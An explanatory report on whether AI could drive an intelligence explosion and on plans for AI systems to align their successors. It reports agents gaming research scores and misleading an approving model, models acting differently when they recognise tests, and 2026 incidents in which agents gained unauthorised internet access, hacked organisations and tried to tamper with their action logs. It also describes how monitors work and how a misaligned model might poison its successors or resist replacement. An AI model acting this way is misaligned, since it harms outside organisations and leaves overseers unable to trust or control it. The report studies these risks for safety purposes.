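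Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour could replace computation. When they ignored the need for large experiments, the two were good substitutes, which would allow a software-driven explosion. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the two were strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The conclusion therefore depends on how large experiments need to be, which the data don't show. Small experiments may be enough, since researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones.

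A shortage of chips would not necessarily keep an explosion slow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, works through a formula in which labour and chips are moderate complements. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With equal weight on labour and chips, the limit is 2 to the fifth power, or 32. At 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days. The speed-up could not compound beyond the limit and would fade as ideas became harder to find, but a few months of it would still meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

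A shortage of chips could also slow progress at the training stage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until the company had more chips to run it on, and automated research would eventually stall. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. In that case, automated researchers limited to a fixed number of chips might find algorithms that make better use of them.

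### Data and tasks that resist automation

The stock of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress beyond 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Human experts can write demonstrations for AI systems to learn from, but they may have little to teach a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid this problem by having a model make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check.

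AI research suits that method fairly well because an automated researcher can change some code, run it and see whether training gets faster, whereas a result in biology may depend on a slow, noisy experiment with living cells. Data shortages might therefore slow the spread of superhuman ability to other fields without stopping the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which algorithms, mathematics and code improve very quickly while abilities that matter more to the wider economy lag behind. The acceleration could still broaden if the automated researchers discovered how to make systems learn from far fewer examples.

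Some research tasks may also resist automation, such as choosing which problems are worth working on. Even one such task can limit progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would come in a spurt and then stop until AI could improve the other process. Some processes are also near their limits. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

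Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests current AI agents run into this sort of limit. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. One explanation is that the agents can find the easy improvements but not the harder ones. The experiment covers a single small task, and newer agents may well get further.

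Hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation reaches them quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they would slow the rest.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for AI to keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and a software-driven explosion can't happen without it. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

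The calculation has three steps. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so research effort must triple each time efficiency does for progress to keep its pace. Judging by the effect of extra computation, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. Those 7 points must therefore make the AI useful enough to triple total research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

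Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added at most about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit. On these figures, the loop in September 2026 had at most about 60 per cent of the strength it needed to sustain itself.

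The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate of pretraining alone, the first and usually largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. If only that figure changes, the requirement falls to about 7 per cent a point, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster than they assume, which would push the requirement back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation devoted to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months.

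They also expect the gain per point to increase, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years could therefore understate what the next few points will add. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems.

### How generation time limits the explosion

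A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. The standard equation leaves out this delay. It assumes that automated researchers improve continuously, as if each small discovery made them more capable at once. On Chan and colleagues' figures, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks by the time progress was ten times as fast, so a three-month run would span about six doublings. If the automated workforce instead improved only when a new model arrived, once every three months, and the other assumptions were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 27 months instead of 17.

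Developers may be able to shorten the wait by upgrading an existing model or making training more efficient, but no one knows how much either method can shorten it.

Ord examined how the generation time affects the shape of growth. In the standard equation, if λ is greater than β, A goes to infinity on a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. In the worked example, this happens about five and a half months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and most people take the date as a sign that the equation will have stopped being accurate before then.

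Ord showed that the asymptote depends on ignoring the generation time. If each generation takes at least a week, only a finite number can fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A remains finite, however large the gains. Growth can still be much faster than exponential. If every generation squared the quality of the last, A would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four steps.

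Growth can reach an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster and needs two years to double their speed. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real chips take time to design and make, so the sequence would soon break down.

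Ord considers it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but these are only a small part of what makes the system capable, and the gains would probably run out unless the model itself improved. He finds it more plausible that growth would start at its human pace, speed up as AI shortens generation times, settle into a fast but steady exponential once they can get no shorter, and level off as the software nears its limits.

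Any figure for how far efficiency can rise before reaching those limits is a guess. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that it could rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after AI research becomes automated. In the worked example, efficiency rises by five factors of ten before progress is ten times as fast, so at the low end of that range the explosion would be nearly over by then. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress reaches that speed after a rise of fewer than three factors of ten.

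Ord's result makes an explosion harder to recognise from early data. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. That is faster than exponential, but it need not lead to an asymptote, and measurements over a limited period can't establish how the growth will continue. The shape of the growth also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

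Ord stresses that none of this makes a fast explosion safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The models so far hold the number and quality of chips fixed. AI can also improve hardware, but those feedback loops take longer to complete.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and the tools around a model. One cycle can take from seconds to months. In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. Design might become very fast, but manufacturing would still take time. In the chip production loop, AI helps invent manufacturing processes and build and run factories, perhaps with robots. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades at the present pace.

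The slower loops could still affect whether progress accelerates. More capable AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues show that under certain assumptions the strengths of these feedbacks add up. If the software loop has 60 per cent of the strength needed for acceleration, the loops through revenue, chips and data could supply the remaining 40 per cent. The resulting acceleration would be more gradual than a software-driven one, because part of it would have to wait for factories and power supplies. It would also be harder to hide, because new factories are easier for outsiders to see than improvements to a company's code.

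### How much time there would be to steer

Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions, progress becomes twice as fast after about nine and a half months and ten times as fast after 17 months. A government that waits for the pace to double would then have less than eight months to act before it reached ten times the original pace, and would probably need some of that time to agree that the doubling was real. In the worked example, it would have about 1.8 years. In both cases, the later stages pass much faster than the early ones, so preparations that take a year or two have to start before the acceleration is obvious.

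Generation time affects how many decisions people get to make. With a new model every three months, there are nine generations in the 27 months before progress is ten times as fast, so people have nine chances to decide whether to train or use the next model. Each improvement is also larger than the last. The first new model multiplies software quality by about 1.4 and the ninth by about 3.5, so a safety test that was adequate for one model becomes less and less informative about its successor. This is one reason some researchers suggest limiting how much capability can rise in a given period.

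Shorter generations make each step smaller but leave less time to examine it. If a developer replaced its model with an improved one every week, it would have made about four newer models by the end of a month-long safety review.

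## Experiments on AI systems that help align their successors

If a company produces a new model every few weeks or months, human researchers may not be able to align each one in time. Most plans for steering an intelligence explosion therefore rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research. The company uses its current model to work out how to align the next one, and people check the work. Once the next model is aligned, it helps align its own successor.

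*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, sets out this plan to criticise it. In their version, people start with AI agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. The agents and human researchers gather evidence about the next generation and combine it to estimate how likely that generation is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new generation and gives it a larger share of the research. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

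Three things must hold in each round. The current model must be trying to help. It must also be capable enough to align a somewhat more capable model, which is why the gap between generations has to stay small. And people must be able to tell good alignment research from bad, or they could mistake a misaligned model for a safe one and deploy it. This last condition matters most, because people also need that ability to check the other two.

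The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for a version of the plan because alignment may take a lot of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few. He focuses on building AI systems that can safely do alignment research about as well as good human researchers, a milestone inspired by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Reaching it doesn't require aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith is most hopeful about empirical work, which people can check much as they check other science, and he expects progress there to help with conceptual questions that are harder to check.

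### Research with a score to improve

Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems beat human experts on a safety research problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a small-scale version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than oneself. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and researchers use those labels to train a stronger model. The goal is for the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels, which would earn a score of 1. A score of 0 means it does no better than the weak model.

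Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23 on a task about which chat responses people prefer. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents started from the human result.

The methods did not always transfer. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they adapted the method badly, but agents may also find tricks that work only on the small models they practise on.

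The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the programming task, they ran the candidate programs to see which worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. They also worked out correct labels by submitting both possible answers and seeing which one raised the score. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. People could spot these tricks because they knew what an honest solution should look like, but they may not know this for harder problems.

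Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems, with ten alignment failures that included deception, power seeking, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the failure and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train the model to imitate a more capable one.

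For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not been working towards. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Using several tests was important because when agents worked towards only one, the improvement did not carry over to others.

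For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

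Human ideas did not help the agents much either. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one. But Wen and colleagues found that agents improved much faster when each started in a different direction. The directions were deliberately vague, and agents did worse with a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Giving agents different starting directions may be more useful than telling them exactly what to try.

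In the experiment closest to the plan itself, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

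This is encouraging, but the early version that Sonnet 5 started from had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In an intelligence explosion, developers would probably keep training their models to become more capable, and a correction that wore off would have to be repeated and checked each time.

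A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts across the main experiments. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that approved proposals. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported. However, Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on suspected cheating by other copies of Opus 4.8, so the true number could be higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

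### Research without a score

The same model did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question, close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to tell when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

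They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But they made poor decisions about what to try and when to stop. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tested a handful of signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

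The agents also had AI reviewers, whose comments are evidence on whether AI can help people recognise bad research. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over some fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a different approach. They treated serious and trivial objections about equally and gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues think that reliable AI reviewers could speed up progress, but they can't say whether theirs were reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

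Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they don't seem to be specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, Opus 4.8's results in the two studies suggest that its performance depends heavily on whether people can define success in advance.

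### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues probably give the best reply to Carlsmith. They argue that even if the agents are not scheming and a solution exists, the plan could fail because alignment research depends on judgements that people make badly. Developers can't give a model real power just to find out how it would behave with it. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models with deliberate faults, and then decide how much the results mean for the real case. Carlsmith's distinction between empirical and conceptual work doesn't remove this difficulty, because people can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment.

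Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI to be harder to find. Training agents to produce research that people approve of will remove only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in a file name and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Later, the agents' arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

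People would also be unable to read everything the AI systems wrote. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents working at full speed would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. People would have to rely on AI summaries, and therefore on the honesty and judgement of the system that wrote them. Lermen adds that progress is usually easier to score in capability research than in alignment research, so automation may speed up capability research more. If so, the difficulty of aligning the models would grow faster than alignment research improved.

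Another problem is that many results may share the same error. Suppose agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is safe. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may be little better than one. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots because they share their training, and human reviewers have common biases too.

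In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, after experimental and theoretical work undermined it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because they might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. This objection is much stronger for later generations of AI than for early ones, whose failures may do only limited damage. That is a reason to use the early rounds to find out how often people misjudge AI research.

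Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to do this. Researchers could give agents problems that people have already solved but that the agents can't have learned about, much as Kirgis and colleagues did. They could also have one team hide errors in a body of research and see how many another team finds. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people make more reliably, but existing methods for this don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

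### How faults could pass to a successor

A model might also pass on its faults through the training data it writes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an experiment in which they told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it was sometimes more likely to name the teacher's, an effect they called subliminal learning. If misaligned goals could spread in the same way, people could read all the training data without detecting them.

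*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to worry less. LoRA makes training less expensive by adjusting only a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. For one size of addition, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training. Without any instructions, the figure was 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a model without the training.

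The challenge doesn't address all of the original finding. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's own service. Nief and colleagues studied only open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that training. The experiments show that filtering data for suspicious content may not be enough. But a preference for wolves is much simpler than a plan to gain power, so the experiments provide little evidence that a whole set of goals would survive the training of a new frontier model.

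Training a model on narrow material can make it misbehave more broadly, which may be a more practical concern. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a well-behaved model, after further training on code with security flaws, could give harmful answers to unrelated messages, even one as ordinary as "I am bored". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found the same effect with other training data, including risky financial advice. Models that learned the narrow material better usually behaved worse in general, although the damage varied a lot from question to question. Changing the training schedule did not avoid the problem.

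Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment. More surprisingly, so did those with the most positive votes, though to a lesser degree. Zhang and colleagues suggest that further training may partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training. If so, retraining models many times would be risky, since even harmless material could do some damage. However, they used only LoRA and relied on other AI models to judge the trained models' answers.

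Good behaviour may also spread, since the methods in Chen and colleagues' study improved results on tests the agents hadn't optimised for. Correcting one failure can make another worse, so the researchers had the agent in the Opus 4.8 experiment work on all ten together. But they could only look for side effects they had thought to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

All these checks are less informative if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being tested can rise during training. A developer could therefore see test results improve without knowing how much the model's behaviour outside tests had improved.

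A model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it. According to figures Lermen collected from Anthropic's reports, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1 per cent of automated audits, and its successor, Opus 4.7, in about 9 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned it in only about 1 per cent, but when researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found signs of such awareness in 29 per cent of transcripts. Suppressing those signals made misbehaviour modestly more common. The model's good conduct therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though the small change suggests that most of it did not.

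In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible because an AI researcher that chose methods by test results alone might favour those that taught its successor to recognise tests. But it depends on measuring that awareness well.

### What happens over twenty generations

Even a small chance of failure adds up when people repeat the plan many times. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of being aligned, given an aligned predecessor, the chance that twenty generations in a row are aligned is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent per generation, it falls to about 36 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all twenty are aligned, each generation's chance of failure must be no more than about 1 in 190.

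These figures treat alignment as all or nothing and assume that the chance of failure never changes. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Chance that a generation goes wrong | Chance that all twenty are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 5 per cent, but people find and repair four faults in five before the model helps to build its successor | 82 per cent |
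| Either 1 per cent every time or 9 per cent every time, with equal probability | 48 per cent |
| 5 per cent at first, halving with each generation | 90 per cent |
| 1 per cent at first, rising by one percentage point with each generation | 10 per cent |

The last two rows roughly match what the plan's supporters hope and what its critics fear. Most of the danger lies in the first few rounds if each generation is better at alignment research and the problem gets no harder, but in the last few if the problem gets harder faster than the research improves. Existing experiments can't show which case is more realistic, because they cover at most one step from a model to its successor. They also can't establish a failure rate as low as 1 per cent, which by a common statistical rule would take about 300 successes in a row.

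The chances also depend on the number of generations. With the nine generations of the earlier example, in which a new model arrives every three months, they are 91 and 63 per cent instead of 82 and 36. But a developer can't make the plan safer just by taking fewer, larger steps, because a larger gap between a model and its successor probably makes each step riskier.

Correlated errors can help or hurt. In the fourth row, the average chance of failure in a single generation is 5 per cent, as in the second, but all twenty generations are more likely to succeed. This is because failures are concentrated in the cases where the method is bad and usually fails somewhere, leaving the cases where it is good and usually works throughout. In the extreme case, where a method works every time or not at all, a 95 per cent chance of success in the first generation is also a 95 per cent chance of success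 in all twenty.

Multiple checks on a model are less effective when they tend to miss the same faults. If three reviewers each miss a dangerous fault one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of the same model and always miss the same faults, all three will still miss it one time in ten, and the two extra reviews will make developers more confident without catching anything more. Developers could reduce this risk by combining human review with AI reviewers that have different training.

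Repair can make up for a high failure rate, but timing matters. In the table's third row, people correct most faults before they can affect the next generation. Suppose instead that people discover faults only later, and that a misaligned generation has an even chance of producing an aligned successor. With a 5 per cent failure rate, the twentieth generation then has about a 91 per cent chance of being aligned. But the chance that all its predecessors were aligned is only about 38 per cent, so the result is acceptable only if a misaligned generation can't do irreversible harm while it is in use.

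A misaligned model might also make the problem harder to fix. Chan and colleagues warn that such systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and a model trying to preserve its goals would have a reason to do so. A developer might respond by retraining from an earlier model, which doesn't require the faulty model's cooperation. Lermen points out that this option could disappear once a system can prevent its own replacement.

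## What company records and incidents show so far

AI companies now publish some figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. In 2026 they disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers, and two companies delayed training or releases over safety concerns. This evidence comes from the places where an intelligence explosion would begin, and some of it concerns models that outside researchers can't study. But the companies gathered most of it themselves and chose what to publish.

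### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic tracks Claude's part in its research with a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, which is full automation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

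In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. People still supervised all of this work, including the part Claude led.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude researched how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude graders then assigned the automation levels.

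Claude did the work, gathered the evidence and graded the result. The grades could be too high or too low, and the separate graders may share Claude's blind spots. Anthropic could check the grades by having people grade a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

Even if the 26 per cent figure were accurate, it wouldn't show how much faster the research goes. If it were a share of working time and Claude reduced that time to zero, the remaining work would take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people spend time supervising the work it leads.

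Anthropic has also reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. This figure measures how much code AI wrote, not how much it contributed to progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more code. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, accept the delay, review less carefully or hand more of the reviewing to AI. The last two are faster but leave people knowing less about the code.

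### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it can receive.

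By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The ratio measures time, not output, although it may sound like three additional researchers, as Jungco (2026) observed in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that spends eight hours on a job a person could do in one counts as a full workday, while an agent that does a week's work in an hour counts as an eighth of a workday.

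OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those are mostly open-ended, leaving them out probably makes the agents look better than they are, since agents do best when success is easy to check.

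Researchers still make most of the decisions. They used agents for more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than its individual measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. The figures from both companies are good evidence that automation is spreading quickly, but much weaker evidence that AI progress has accelerated. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains are not yet large enough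 for an intelligence explosion.

### Agents that exceeded their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents work separately on tests of hacking skill. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board and gained internet access without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

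In an update a week after announcing the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the pre-release model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A safety review just before release comes too late to prevent an incident like this one. This timing matters for a controlled explosion because AI systems would do most of the work of building their successors before the public could use them.

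In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

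Other companies had similar incidents. The list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes these:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | The company announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. |
| 30 July | Anthropic | After reviewing 141,000 test runs, the company announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. |
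| 5 August | Meta | Its Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, after a setup mistake gave it internet access. |
| 18 September | Google | The company disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity skills. |

Several of these incidents happened in hacking tests, where a model that attacks the wrong computer may otherwise be doing what the tester asked. They are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do such things in ordinary work. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September are more informative, because the agents had been searching US government websites and gathering information. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that in one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere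 without being told to. The agents did not appear to have disclosed anything secret, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

Omohundro argued that a system could break into other machines simply because it would help the system reach its goal, and some of the 2026 behaviour fits that argument. In July, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways round it. Companies want an automated researcher to be persistent, so they can't solve the problem just by building models that give up easily.

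The incidents are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take power. An agent can break rules to finish a task without having any lasting aim of its own. People also discovered these intrusions and could still shut the systems down. A far more capable system might hide its actions better, but it might also understand its instructions better or have better training. The incidents do show that several leading companies could not reliably contain the models they had in 2026. Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes in test setup, which companies can correct, but more capable agents will probably be better at finding the mistakes that remain.

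### How few cases reach a person

In August, Anthropic's busiest internal platform had roughly 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at once. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions.

The low rate could mean that the agents nearly always behaved well or that the monitor missed much of what they did wrong. Anthropic could learn more by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor caught.

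A second system looks for problems that develop more gradually. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Human oversight at Anthropic therefore already depends on AI systems to choose what people see, the arrangement Lermen expected in a company with thousands of automated researchers.

Mint also reports that safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The share was about 12 per cent for research carried out by AI. IT之家 notes that Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less computation than training a leading model, so these shares don't measure the company's whole safety effort.

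### OpenAI's pauses

A company that hopes to steer an intelligence explosion must be willing to slow down when its own evidence gives it reason to. OpenAI did so twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead.

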